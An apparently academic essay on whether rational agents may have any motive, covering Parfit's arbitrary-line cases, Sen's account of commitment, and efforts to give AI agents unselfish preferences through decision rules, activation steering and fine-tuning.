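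### Arbitrary lines

Parfit thinks Hume went wrong by assuming that reasoning concerns only beliefs. In Parfit's view, there are also reasons for acting, and someone's reason for acting is seldom just that she wants to. If she helps a man in need, her reason is that he needs help. A desire can therefore be irrational because its object is in no respect worth wanting. This doesn't apply to physical likes and dislikes. Parfit loves cold showers and other people hate them, and neither he nor they are making a mistake.

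If someone asks the man who draws the line at a mile why he helped one flood victim and not another, he can mention only the distance. Parfit objects that the distance is purely positional, so it makes no difference to how badly the victims are suffering, and that the line is arbitrary. He makes the same point about time. Many people care less about a pain the further in the future it is. Parfit compares them with an imaginary man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. People with the ordinary bias can at least say that their concern shrinks as the pain gets more distant. The imaginary man's concern halves between week 52 and week 53, and he cannot name any difference between those weeks that justifies the drop.

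Parfit doesn't explain at length why other patterns of concern aren't open to the same criticism, but these two objections suggest an answer. Equal concern for everyone doesn't distinguish between people. Greater concern for one's own community is based on ties such as friendship and shared institutions, which are more than facts about position. Someone who cares about nobody else does distinguish between people, but she feels her own pain and not theirs, which is hardly like the difference between two sides of a circle on a map.

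Some real communities have boundaries as arbitrary as the mile. Suppose a council redraws a district boundary, and a woman stops caring about the families who are now outside it. She has the same problem as Parfit's man. But if she cares about these families because their children go to school with hers, she will still care about them after the boundary moves. Whether her partiality is open to criticism depends on what she is responding to.

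*Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), by the philosopher Richard Chappell, broadens the criticism by objecting that such preferences fail to treat like cases alike. Chappell also argues that an amoral person who values his friends for their own sake has reason to value people in general, because this would make his desires more unified. This seems to prove more than Parfit wanted. If desires become more rational whenever someone extends them to similar cases, then preferring one's own community is also open to criticism, though Parfit had said it was not irrational.

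One of Chappell's readers took the argument further. Once you have extended your concern from yourself to all people, you could extend it to all organisms, then from happiness to every other emotion, and so on until you reached the most unified preference possible, indifference between all outcomes. Chappell replied that only some distinctions matter. It isn't arbitrary to prefer happiness to misery, but it is hard to see any good reason to prefer pain on one day of the week to pain on another. This reply is sensible, but it means that unity doesn't separate rational preferences from irrational ones. Chappell needs a prior judgement about which differences matter, and a follower of Hume will ask what false belief someone who judges differently has.

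### Agony on a Tuesday

Chappell's remark about days of the week refers to the other famous case in the same pages of *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit imagines a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He will choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is just a conventional name. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday-Indifference and thinks it is irrational because the day is no reason to prefer the worse pain.

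Sharon Street defended the man in 2009. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2020) includes her among those who think that all of a person's reasons come from their present desires, so future agony gives them no reason to act now unless they care about it now. Chappell describes Street's defence and responds to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

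Street distinguishes two versions of the man. In one, his preferences change at midnight, so he schedules the agony on Monday, tries to escape it on Tuesday, and is glad on Wednesday that it happened. His preferences at different times conflict, almost as if another person took over his body once a week, and this conflict distracts from the question of whether any single preference is irrational.

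In the other version, his attitude stays the same all week, including on Tuesday. Street imagines such a person, called Indy, in detail. On Tuesdays Indy feels the pain but is detached from it, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, so he doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. Once we picture this, his willingness to have the operation on a Tuesday no longer looks mad.

Chappell replies that Street has changed the case. Indy's detachment doesn't depend on his knowing what day it is. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His Tuesday pains differ from his other pains, and this difference could explain his preference just as well as the date. To test indifference to Tuesdays as such, we need someone whose pains feel the same on Tuesdays as on other days, and who discounts some of them only because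 of the date.

Chappell has Indy choose whether a machine will give him intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he picks Tuesday, the machine will make sure that he can't detach himself from the suffering, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays, so he never had Future-Tuesday-Indifference. If he still picks Tuesday, then in Chappell's view he only seemed to have good sense.

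This works against the claim that the Tuesday man looks reasonable once we imagine him properly, but it doesn't refute Hume. An Indy who picks Tuesday has no false belief when he chooses, and Chappell acknowledges that his verdict on this Indy rests on intuition. Street can accept that this Indy is bizarre and still deny that he has made an error.

Her defence is even harder to apply to the man with the mile. It made the Tuesday man look reasonable by changing the pain he didn't care about, but the pain that the man with the mile doesn't care about is other people's, and his detachment can't make it hurt them less. We could imagine that his sympathy doesn't reach that far, so that distant victims don't distress him even before he learns where they live. If he gives money to relieve his own distress, his behaviour makes sense, but he isn't an altruist, because he doesn't want his neighbours'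 good for its own sake. If he does want it for its own sake, the people outside the mile are suffering in the same way as his neighbours, and he can again cite only the distance as his reason for treating them differently.

The version with changing preferences does have a counterpart. If the man is about to move to the other side of town, he might vote to close the clinic in his future neighbourhood, and after he moves he will campaign to reopen it. No such reversal happens as long as he stays at home, and in this respect he is easier to defend than the Tuesday man, who will suffer from his own choice and object to it when the day comes. The people who object to the choices of the man with the mile are the victims he neglected. They can accuse him of injustice or callousness, but it is much less obvious that they can accuse him of irrationality.

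### The Self-interest Theory

The views discussed so far don't single out unselfish motives as irrational. Hume allows them all, and Parfit criticises the man only for where his concern stops. An older view, which Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory, does challenge them. It holds that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself over his whole life, giving equal weight to every part of his future, and that it is irrational for anyone to do what he believes will be worse for himself.

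Economic rationality combines good choice with an assumption about what the agent happens to want. If an economist assumes that someone is self-interested and he turns out to be an altruist, she was mistaken about what he wants. A believer in the Self-interest Theory would instead think that he is acting irrationally, at least when his altruism leaves him worse off overall.

Parfit tests the Self-interest Theory with a case he calls My Heroic Death, in which he chooses to die painfully in order to save several other people. He knows the facts, is thinking clearly, and wants to save them more than he wants anything else. He also knows that if he let them die, he would feel no lasting remorse and the rest of his life would be well worth living, so his choice doesn't benefit him. On the Self-interest Theory, his act is irrational. Since he does what he most wants to do, the act can be irrational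 only if the desire is. A believer in the theory therefore has to hold that caring most about oneself is more rational than caring most about the lives of several other people. Parfit sees no reason to accept this. He says the same about an artist or scientist who would give up some of her own happiness for a masterpiece or a discovery. He admits that his argument isn't decisive.

He also suggests why the theory seems more plausible than it is. People have taught it for over two thousand years, and for much of this time they also believed that wrongdoers would go to Hell. If that were true, morality and self-interest would never conflict, even when people sacrificed themselves for others.

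Parfit's other objection is that the Self-interest Theory can be attacked from two sides. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century philosopher, had asked why someone should sacrifice his own happiness for the greater happiness of another, and then why he should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. A believer in the Self-interest Theory answers the moralist's challenge, the first of these, by saying that a reason can be a reason for him without being a reason for everybody. But Parfit argues that a believer in the Present-aim Theory can similarly say that a reason can be a reason for him *now* without being a reason for him at other times. If the Self-interest theorist replies that it makes no difference when a benefit comes, the moralist will answer that it makes no difference who gets it. The Self-interest theorist wants to be partial between people and impartial between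 times, so the arguments he uses against one opponent help the other.

He could reply that people differ from times, because I will still be myself tomorrow but will never be you. David Sobel, who doesn't defend the Self-interest Theory, uses a similar thought to argue that future reasons are also present ones. As Shemmer reports his view, a person lasts through time, so it isn't arbitrary for her reasons to reflect the concerns of every part of her life. Shemmer answers that his birthday in ten years will be *his* birthday, but it doesn't follow that he should celebrate it today. He also imagines that he will one day lose his intellectual interests and live for money. It is hard to believe that he must start saving now for a life he doesn't find attractive.

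Even if Sobel were right, this would not rescue the Self-interest Theory. The hero could have been perfectly prudent until he died because, as Parfit points out, someone can accept that she should care equally about all parts of her life and still deny that she should care about her own life more than anything else.

### Whether reason requires concern for others

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel defended morality against egoism by comparing altruism with prudence. A prudent person takes tomorrow's toothache seriously today because she sees the present as one time among others, all equally real. Nagel argued that, in the same way, someone who sees herself as one person among others, all equally real, must take their reasons seriously. On his view, a reason to relieve someone's pain is a reason for anyone who can relieve it. Parfit notes that on views of this kind, prudence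 becomes the part of benevolence that concerns oneself.

If Nagel's argument works, a man who cares only about people within a mile of him is wrong to disregard everyone else, and a person who cares about nobody else is even more wrong. Castelfranchi's claim that a rational agent can have any motive would then fail for selfish motives, and the benevolent agent would be the rational one. According to Parfit, the argument would also refute most of common-sense morality, which lets people put their families first. By the time Parfit was writing, Nagel had accepted that some reasons are reasons only for particular people.

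A follower of Hume will reply that Nagel moves too quickly from a fact about reality to a claim about reasons. I can agree that your toothache is as real as mine, and that you have as much reason to get rid of yours as I have to get rid of mine, but it doesn't follow that your reason is also mine. Parfit has the egoist reply similarly to those who appeal to the point of view of the whole, saying that he is not the whole and may keep to his own point of view. Benevolent people find the step from "equally real" to "equally my concern" natural, and Hume would say that this is because they are benevolent.

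Most followers of Hume accept only one rule of rationality, that one should take the means to one's ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that this rule cannot hold without others. If my end is just whatever I turn out to want most, I can never break the rule, because skipping the dentist only shows that I wanted to avoid the drill more than I wanted healthy teeth. And unless I ought to pursue an end, it is hard to see why I ought to take the means to it.

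The claim that a person could never break the rule resembles the complaint that any conduct counts as consistent. The same answer works for both, since a person can choose against a ranking that we fixed in advance.

Shemmer describes Sobel's answer to the question of why the instrumental rule has any authority. Sobel thinks we already have reasons because of what we care about, and that principles of rationality direct those reasons towards actions that will work, rather than creating new ones. For example, someone who wants her neighbour to recover has a reason to fetch the medicine because she cares about the neighbour, and no separate command to be efficient is needed. Shemmer agrees that followers of this view accept the instrumental rule, but insists that they must justify every principle of rationality by appealing to what the agent cares about. They can probably do this for the instrumental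 rule, since following it is how a person gets what she cares about, but it is much harder to do for a rule about what she should care about.

Korsgaard has such a rule in mind. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that when I treat my ends as worth pursuing, I implicitly value my own humanity, meaning my capacity to set ends for myself, and that I must then value the same capacity in other people. This argument has a gap like the one in Nagel's, since I might value the capacity in myself because it is mine. Korsgaard responds that reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so anyone who understands another person's reason must already feel some pressure to act on it. But a chess player can understand perfectly well why her opponent wants to take her queen without feeling any pressure to help.

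Street's own position, which she calls Humean constructivism, denies that anyone can derive particular values from the idea of a rational agent alone. Maclure, in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, defends a version of it against both Korsgaard's kind of theory and moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. Some philosophers also use moral realism to object that an artificial mind could not have just any goal. Maclure adds a requirement of coherence, which would rule out some combinations of values. The man with the mile might still satisfy it, depending on whether coherence includes treating like cases alike, as Chappell thinks it does.

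### What "any motive" can mean

The table shows how each view treats an agent who cares equally about everyone, the man with the mile, and an agent who cares only about herself.

| View | Cares equally about everyone | Cares greatly only within a mile | Cares only about herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deliberative | Allowed if it survives reflection | Allowed if it survives reflection | Allowed if it survives reflection |
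| Critical | Allowed | Open to criticism | Perhaps allowed |
| Self-interest Theory | Irrational to act on at a net cost to oneself | Irrational to act on at a net cost to oneself | Required |
| Nagel in 1970 | Required | Irrational | Irrational |
| Korsgaard | Allowed | Irrational if people outside have no value for him | Irrational |

The "perhaps" is there because Parfit leaves open whether reason requires people to care about the needs of others. If it does, an agent who cares only about herself is irrational on the Critical version too.

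Castelfranchi's claim is true without restriction only on the Instrumental version, and even there the agent needs a ranking. On the Deliberative version, "any motive" must mean any motive the agent would keep if she knew the facts and thought clearly. On the Critical version, it covers many kinds of motive but excludes those that depend on arbitrary lines. For Nagel and Korsgaard, it can only mean that people may have different projects and attachments as long as they give everyone the regard they owe them, and Nagel's early argument barely allows even that. On the Self-interest Theory, it means little more than that people may find different things good for themselves.

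All of these philosophers can accept that the man with the mile chooses well by his own preferences, and add that those preferences are defective or that he has reasons he doesn't recognise. The remaining dispute is whether someone can be subjectively rational and still fail to do what he has most reason to do. This dispute matters less for benevolent agents than it might seem, because only the Self-interest Theory condemns a general concern for other people, and only when the agent ends up worse off.

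## Whether acting from commitment fits inside preference

Parfit's hero dies for other people because he wants to save them more than he wants anything else. Decision theory can easily describe him with a ranking that puts their lives first. But people also do unselfish things they don't want to do, such as visiting relatives they can't stand or owning up to mistakes nobody would have traced to them. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) argued that economists describe such acts badly because they expect one ranking to represent a person's choices, her welfare and her idea of what she ought to do.

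This is a problem for Castelfranchi's claim. He allowed an agent any motive by letting it rank outcomes in any order. If some unselfish people act against their own rankings, changing the ranking will not describe them.

### Two boys and two apples

Sen tells a story about two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B immediately takes the large one. A is upset and says this was grossly unfair. B asks why, and which apple A would have taken if he had been choosing. A replies that he would of course have taken the smaller one. B says triumphantly that A has nothing to complain about, because he got the smaller one.

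Sen thinks that B wins this round of the argument, but he takes A's anger as evidence of why A would have chosen the small apple. If A would have chosen it because he enjoys seeing B enjoy the large one, he has lost nothing, since B has the large apple either way. His anger suggests that he wanted the large apple himself and would have left it for B for some other reason, such as good manners. If so, he would have chosen the apple that made him less happy.

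Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Sympathy means that another person's welfare affects your own. In a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), he explains that if hearing about torture makes you sick, you feel sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Sen first defined commitment as choosing an act that you believe will leave you worse off than another available act would, so someone who ends up worse off because he miscalculated doesn't qualify.

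Sen regarded action based on sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, because a sympathetic person is pleased by other people's pleasure and pained by their pain. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, shows that Sen had a narrow class of acts in mind. An act is based on sympathy only if it benefits both someone else and the person who does it, and she does it to get her own benefit. A woman who wants her neighbour to recover will probably be pleased when he does, but if she would have helped him without the pleasure, her act is not based on sympathy in this sense.

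The apple story is weaker evidence of commitment than Sen suggests. A might enjoy B's pleasure and still resent how B grabbed the large apple without thinking of him. The economist Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the story shows what commitment is. In a chapter on the example, Peacock describes A as following a norm, which fits the story well because A would have obeyed a rule of politeness and is angry that B broke it.

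### Egoism by definition

B's argument resembles the economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, which underlies the GARP test. Economists using the theory infer a person's utility from her choices, so if she chooses consistently, she counts as maximising her own utility whatever she chooses. If an economist then calls her utility her interest or her welfare, a "raving altruist" counts as pursuing his own interests just as much as an egoist does. Sen called this "definitional egoism". Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, had preached against the same move in the 1720s.

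The theory rests on the idea that we can learn what people prefer only by watching them choose. Sen compared this to an examination question in which candidates had to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and then answer, "Whom would you choose?" He objected that we can learn about preferences in other ways, as B could have done by listening to A's complaint, and that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one.

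Sen agreed with Samuelson that the theory is not meaningless, because people's choices could turn out to be inconsistent. But he thought inconsistency was hard to establish in daily life, because people like variety and their tastes change. He expected a poll of economists to find some who thought the theory could not be falsified, some who thought it could be but had not been, and some who thought it was obviously false. Andreoni and Miller later avoided much of the difficulty of establishing inconsistency by having each student make all her decisions in one session.

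Castelfranchi can accept the charge of definitional egoism, because he also denied that utility is something an agent wants. Sen's other complaint is a bigger problem for him. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments*, acting from commitment means choosing an outcome that we don't "subjectively prefer". This is a stronger claim than that the outcome is worse for us. If it is right, a committed person does not choose by her preferences at all.

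### A promise to someone she dislikes

Suppose Clara promised a colleague, Victor, that she would help him move house on Saturday. She now dislikes him, and someone has offered her £200 for a day's work that Saturday. If she takes the job, Victor will have to pay a removal firm £150, unless she pretends to be ill and pays for the firm herself, which would suit him just as well as her help. Nobody would find out, and she doesn't expect to feel guilty about breaking her promise or to enjoy the day with Victor.

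| Option | Clara | Victor |
|---|---|---|
| Help as promised | £0 | £0 |
| Take the job and send the firm | £50 | £0 |
| Take the job and let Victor pay | £200 | −£150 |

Clara helps as promised. An economically rational agent would take the job and let Victor pay. We can model benevolence by adding Victor's payoff, weighted by w, to her own. Helping then scores 0, sending the firm scores 50, and letting Victor pay scores 200 − 150w. If w is less than 1, she lets Victor pay. If it is more than 1, she sends the firm. She doesn't help at any w, because the firm does Victor as much good and leaves her £50 better off. Caring about Victor, however much, therefore would not explain why she helps.

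Concern for the pair as a group also doesn't explain why Clara helps. Their combined payoff is £0 if she helps and £50 under each of the other options, so someone who wanted the largest total would not turn up on Saturday. Castelfranchi's examples of unselfish motives all concern how people fare, whereas Clara helps because she promised.

Sen himself proposed that people rank their rankings. By Clara's interests, letting Victor pay comes first, then sending the firm, then helping. By her principles, the order is reversed. A compromise might put sending the firm first, then helping, then letting Victor pay. Clara may think it best to act on her principles, second best to act on the compromise, and worst to act on her interests. If she sends the firm, she falls short of her own standards but does better by them than if she had let Victor pay. Neither a list of her actual choices nor a single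 ranking that represented her idea of perfect conduct would show this. The same structure can describe a smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes that she didn't.

Sen mocked the economists' agent as a fool "decked in the glory of his one all-purpose preference ordering". His alternative describes Clara's conflict much better, but it doesn't determine which ranking she will act on. She might think it best to act on her principles and still take the job. To predict or explain what she does on Saturday, we need to know how the conflict ends.

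### Preference with everything considered

Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, divide Sen's critique into three steps. Sen argues that commitment is important in human behaviour, that rational choice theory as most economists interpret it cannot accommodate commitment, and that we therefore need a different theory of rational action. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Philip Pettit accept that commitment is important but think rational choice theory can accommodate it.

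Hausman proposes that "preference" should mean an all-things-considered ranking, so Clara's preference already takes account of her dislike of Victor, the £200 and her promise. Suppose she gives no weight to Victor's payoff and treats keeping her promise as worth £250. Helping scores 250, letting Victor pay scores 200, and sending the firm scores 50. She therefore prefers helping in Hausman's sense, although she would have a better Saturday if she didn't help. With these numbers, she would have taken the job if it had paid £300. If she would have refused the job at any wage, we can rank every option in which she keeps her promise above every option in which she breaks it, and the ranking is still complete and transitive.

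Much of the conflict between Sen and Hausman comes from the word "preference". Peacock quotes Sen's remark that commitment destroys the "crucial assumption" that a chosen alternative must be at least as good as the others *for the person choosing it*. Clara's choice violates that assumption, but Castelfranchi's claim requires only a ranking, whether or not it follows what is good for her. The £250 is not a benefit she receives, so including it in the ranking doesn't make her an egoist.

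This reading creates a problem for economists, who often infer from someone's choices how much a thing is worth to her and then count that amount as a gain. Clara gave up £200 to help Victor, so an economist who followed this practice would conclude that she got at least £200 worth of benefit from carrying his furniture, when in fact she got none. If preferences include commitments, we cannot tell from a person's choices how well off she is without knowing why she made them.

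Rules like A's cause Hausman a different problem. Suppose A likes larger apples better but never takes the largest one on offer. Given a small apple and a large one, he takes the small one. If someone adds a huge apple, he takes the large one. No ranking of the three apples can produce both choices, because adding an apple he doesn't take changes his choice between the other two. Sen later made the same point about someone who is too polite to take the biggest slice of cake.

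To fit A's choices into a ranking, Hausman needs to describe outcomes by more than which apple A gets. Taking the large apple when it is the largest must count as a different outcome from taking it when a larger one is left for someone else. This is reasonable because A's manners concern that difference. As in the dictator experiments, an observer who fixes the description of outcomes in advance can still detect inconsistency in A's choices.

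### Whether anyone acts without a goal of their own

Sen's view became more radical in the 1980s. According to Peter and Schmid, he came to think that commitment breaks the link between a person's choices and her own goals, as well as her welfare. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen holds that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even if those include unselfish ones. If he is right, attributing unselfish goals to people is not enough to describe all their unselfish behavior.

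In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen gives the example of a passenger in a window seat enjoying the sun. The man beside her asks her to pull down the shade so that he can see a computer game on his screen. She thinks the game is silly and a waste of his time, but she pulls down the shade. In Sen's view, she can let him get on with it without sharing his goal or adopting any goal of improving his life.

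Pettit accepts that other people's goals can change ours. Clara's promise made helping Victor on Saturday one of her goals, and it can remain one after she stops liking him. But Pettit doubts that anyone ever acts on a goal that is in no way her own. He would presumably look for a goal the passenger does have, such as being considerate to the people around her. Peter and Schmid report that he distinguishes "phenomenal" from "non-phenomenal" desires, roughly, desires that a person feels and aims that we can attribute to her because they guide what she does. Clara feels no desire to spend her Saturday with Victor, but keeping her word is one of her aims.

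Ann Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation* presents the problem as a dilemma. If Clara's motivation comes from outside her, carrying the furniture does not express her own agency. If it comes from inside her, her commitment has not displaced her goals, because keeping the promise is one of them. Cudd tries to accommodate Sen with a broader theory of agency. Hans Bernhard Schmid argues instead that the goals can belong to a group, so that a committed person acts as a member of a team. This might explain why a footballer passes to a teammate who will get the credit for scoring, but it fits Clara and Victor less well, because they are hardly a team.

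Cudd's dilemma seems to me decisive against the strongest version of Sen's claim, at least for Clara.

A person who carries boxes because she promised to is trying to keep her promise. If somebody had hypnotised her into carrying them, she would not be keeping it.

Even so, her goal is unusual. Suppose that by letting Victor down, Clara could get two other colleagues to keep promises they would otherwise break. Someone whose goal was for people to keep as many promises as possible would let Victor down. If Clara still helps him, her goal must be that *she* keeps *her* promise. Peacock's chapter on the apples connects commitment with agent relativity, which means that a reason refers to the person who has it. Clara's goal is about herself without being selfish, and an agent can have such a goal only if the outcomes they rank specify who did what.

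### The reason for the choice

Suppose the job falls through and Victor offers Clara £40 for helping, which is more than her free Saturday is worth to her. Helping is now the best option for her, so by Sen's first definition she is no longer acting from commitment. This is odd, because she is doing the same thing for the same reason. Sen therefore gave a broader definition, under which an act can count as commitment even if it happens to maximise the person's welfare, as long as the person would have done it even if it did not. Clara meets this definition because she was willing to help when it cost her £200.

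Peacock concludes that expected welfare cannot distinguish commitment from sympathy. A committed person may expect her choice to be the best for her, the worst, or anything in between, but she acts for a moral reason that she would have acted on whatever welfare she expected. He uses "moral" broadly, to include loyalty to a class or a community, so a striker who gives up her wages for her fellow workers can be committed without caring about humanity in general.

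This also removes an overlap that Peacock finds in Sen's definitions. Suppose Clara liked Victor and helped him for the pleasure of it, which was worth £60 to her, although she could have earned £200 elsewhere. She expects to be worse off than she could have been, so she meets the first definition of commitment, but she is acting for her own pleasure, which Peacock counts as sympathy. Such cases are probably rare, because someone who wanted only to be better off would take the £200 unless she was content with a good enough result.

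Peacock treats commitment as based on reasons rather than preferences, which seems to conflict with Hausman's reading. Dora made Victor the same promise as Clara, but she goes because she loves lifting heavy furniture and values a day of it at £250. Both women rank the three options in the same order, with the same scores, so we can't tell from their rankings that Clara is keeping her word and Dora is enjoying herself.

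If Victor releases them from their promises, however, Clara will take the job and Dora will still turn up. A ranking that covers situations with and without a promise can therefore represent much of the difference between Clara and Dora. It still doesn't include anyone's reasons, but leaving reasons out of a theory of preference doesn't imply that people have none. Peacock's distinction is compatible with Hausman's ranking as long as nobody takes the ranking for a complete account of why Clara acts.

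Sen conceded something similar in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), acknowledging that we can often represent a rule that someone imposes on herself *as if* it were a preference. He thought that this formal equivalence left out much of what we want to understand about the person, but it is most of what matters for Castelfranchi's claim. On Hausman's reading, Clara can be subjectively rational when she helps a man she dislikes at a cost of £200, and so can A when he leaves the largest apple. This reading requires "any motive" to include rules and promises, which a weight on other people's payoffs cannot represent, and it means that an agent's preferences no longer show what is good for it.

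## Giving artificial agents unselfish motives

Castelfranchi was speaking to people who build agents, who need to know whether they can change an agent's goals without damaging its reasoning. With the programs of the 1980s and 1990s they usually could, because programmers could write an agent's goals and its planning method as separate pieces of code. A language model acquires both in training, and its goals aren't written in any line of its code.

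### Benevolence as an assumption and as a rule

Early researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, which divides a problem among several programs, assumed that the programs would help one another. In the contract net, which Reid Smith described in 1980, a program announces a task, other programs bid according to how well they could do it, and the best bidder does the work. The bidders get nothing in return. This arrangement makes sense when one designer owns all the programs and wants them to solve one problem.

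In *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth called this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it. Programs that serve different people will sometimes have conflicting goals, so Rosenschein and Genesereth let each agent pursue its own payoff and gave the agents a way to make binding promises. Two selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma can then each promise to cooperate if the other does, and both get a payoff of 3 instead of 1. This is close to the first of Castelfranchi's two ways of serving a group, since it changes the agents' situation but not their motives.

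In *Towards a Social Level Characterisation of Socially Responsible Agents* (1997), Nick Jennings and Jose Campos made concern for others part of an agent's decision rule. Under this rule, an agent may choose an action if the action's joint benefit is greater than its joint loss. The joint benefit combines the gains to the agent and its society, and the joint loss combines their losses.

Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma gives its partner's payoff the same weight as its own. If the partner cooperates, switching from defection to cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3. If the partner defects, the switch lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4. In both cases, the rule permits switching to cooperation but not switching back.

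The rule is looser than a desire for the largest total, because it can permit several actions, and the agent then needs some other way to choose between them. The designer must also decide how much a gain to society should count against a loss to the agent. If society counts for nothing, the agent is selfish. Changing this weight doesn't affect the code that predicts the results of each action, so the designer can replace the agent's motive without changing its reasoning.

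### Altering a model's generosity from inside

The simplest way to give a language model a motive is to describe one in the prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with the dictator game in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, to divide $100 between itself and another player. By default it gave away 46.4 per cent on average. When told it was a generous decision maker, it gave 49.1 per cent, and when told it was selfish, it gave 22.1 per cent. People give about 28 per cent in dictator games, but the comparison is loose because the model had no money to lose and no real recipient.

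Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what the word "selfish" changed inside the model. A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, which each layer revises. These lists are hard to interpret because a single number helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject or idea.

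Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal state at the end of the generous prompt and the selfish one, subtracted one from the other, and measured how much of the difference lay along each feature. They repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, which changed the sum of money or used words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", and discarded any feature that didn't change in the same direction every time. They kept the 2,048 remaining features with the largest average difference, out of more than eight million in the dictionary.

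To test whether the chosen features cause generous answers or only accompany them, Zhang and colleagues ran the selfish prompt again and overwrote those features with their values from the generous prompt. This raised giving, and the opposite replacement lowered it. Most of the effect came from 328 features that are relatively more active when the model solves arithmetic and logic problems than when it judges, for example, whether a film review is positive. Overwriting these features under the generous prompt cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a random set of the same size, drawn from features without a clear link to either kind of task.

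They then combined the differences into one adjustment that they could add to or subtract from the model's internal state, under a prompt that described the model as neither generous nor selfish. The adjustment also worked in games they hadn't used to find it. In a trust game, an investor decides how much of $100 to send to a partner, who receives triple that amount and may return some of it. The model sent 16.4 per cent without the adjustment, 43.2 per cent with it added and 2.8 per cent with it subtracted.

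These changes are large, but they may not reflect a change in altruism. An investor who expects to get back more than a third of the tripled sum will profit by sending everything, so the adjustment may have altered the model's prediction about its partner. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses. The adjustment raised the smallest offer that the model would accept. A responder who cared about the proposer would accept smaller offers, since a refusal costs both players money. A preference for even splits would explain this result better than concern for the other player would, and it would explain the dictator game result equally well. Some of the features also promote words like "split" and "equal".

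Zhang and colleagues wanted to check that the adjustment hadn't simply changed how the model produces numbers, so they tried it on three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The ball costs $1, though many people think of $2 first. The adjustment made a negligible difference to the model's answers on all three.

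That is a reasonable check on numbers, but it is very weak evidence that the model's reasoning was unharmed. The puzzles are famous and may have appeared many times in the model's training data. The model had to reply with only a whole number, so it could not work through the problem in writing. An unchanged answer may also have been wrong both times. There is some reason to expect damage, because the features that changed giving the most are the ones the model uses relatively more in arithmetic and logic. Finding out would require testing the altered model on hundreds of multi-step problems, and even then the result might not hold for models many times larger.

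Such a test would still not show whether the altered model chooses well by its new preferences, which subjective rationality also requires. Zhang and colleagues did vary the price of giving. In one version the other player received a quarter of what the model passed, and in another he received four times what it passed. Someone who wants equal payoffs would pass $80 in the first version and $20 in the second, while someone who wants the largest total would pass nothing in the first and everything in the second. Adding the adjustment raised giving in both versions. It may have strengthened the model's concern for the other player, or it may have pushed the model towards larger transfers regardless of their effect. A GARP test on the altered model would help to distinguish these explanations.

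### Training a model on a utility function

A designer can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour she wants. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) began with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was unusually cooperative. In a prisoner's dilemma where the second player sees the first player's move, GPT-4o responded to cooperation by cooperating 98 per cent of the time, and its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. Human subjects in an earlier experiment had responded to cooperation by cooperating 31 per cent of the time. GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates when prompts described it as self-interested or as moral.

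Lu and colleagues then trained two versions of the model. One was supposed to maximise its own expected payoff. The other was supposed to be *homo moralis*, a type of agent that the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed, partly because they thought natural selection could favour it. Its utility is

u = (1 − κ) × (its expected payoff) + κ × (its payoff if its partner used the same strategy)

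where κ is a number between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5.

In one example, mutual cooperation gives each player 81 points and mutual defection gives each 38. A lone defector gets 90 and leaves the other player with 34. The agent is equally likely to move first or second, and it expects its partner to behave like the human subjects. The best selfish strategy is to cooperate when moving first, since the partner may cooperate in return, and to defect when moving second. The table compares this strategy with one that also returns the partner's cooperation when moving second.

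| Strategy | Expected payoff | Payoff if both players use it | Utility at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, never return cooperation | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate first, return cooperation | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |

*Homo moralis* therefore gives up 1.5 points to return cooperation. It isn't altruistic, because its utility function gives no weight to the partner's payoff. It resembles Clara, who keeps her promise without caring how Victor fares.

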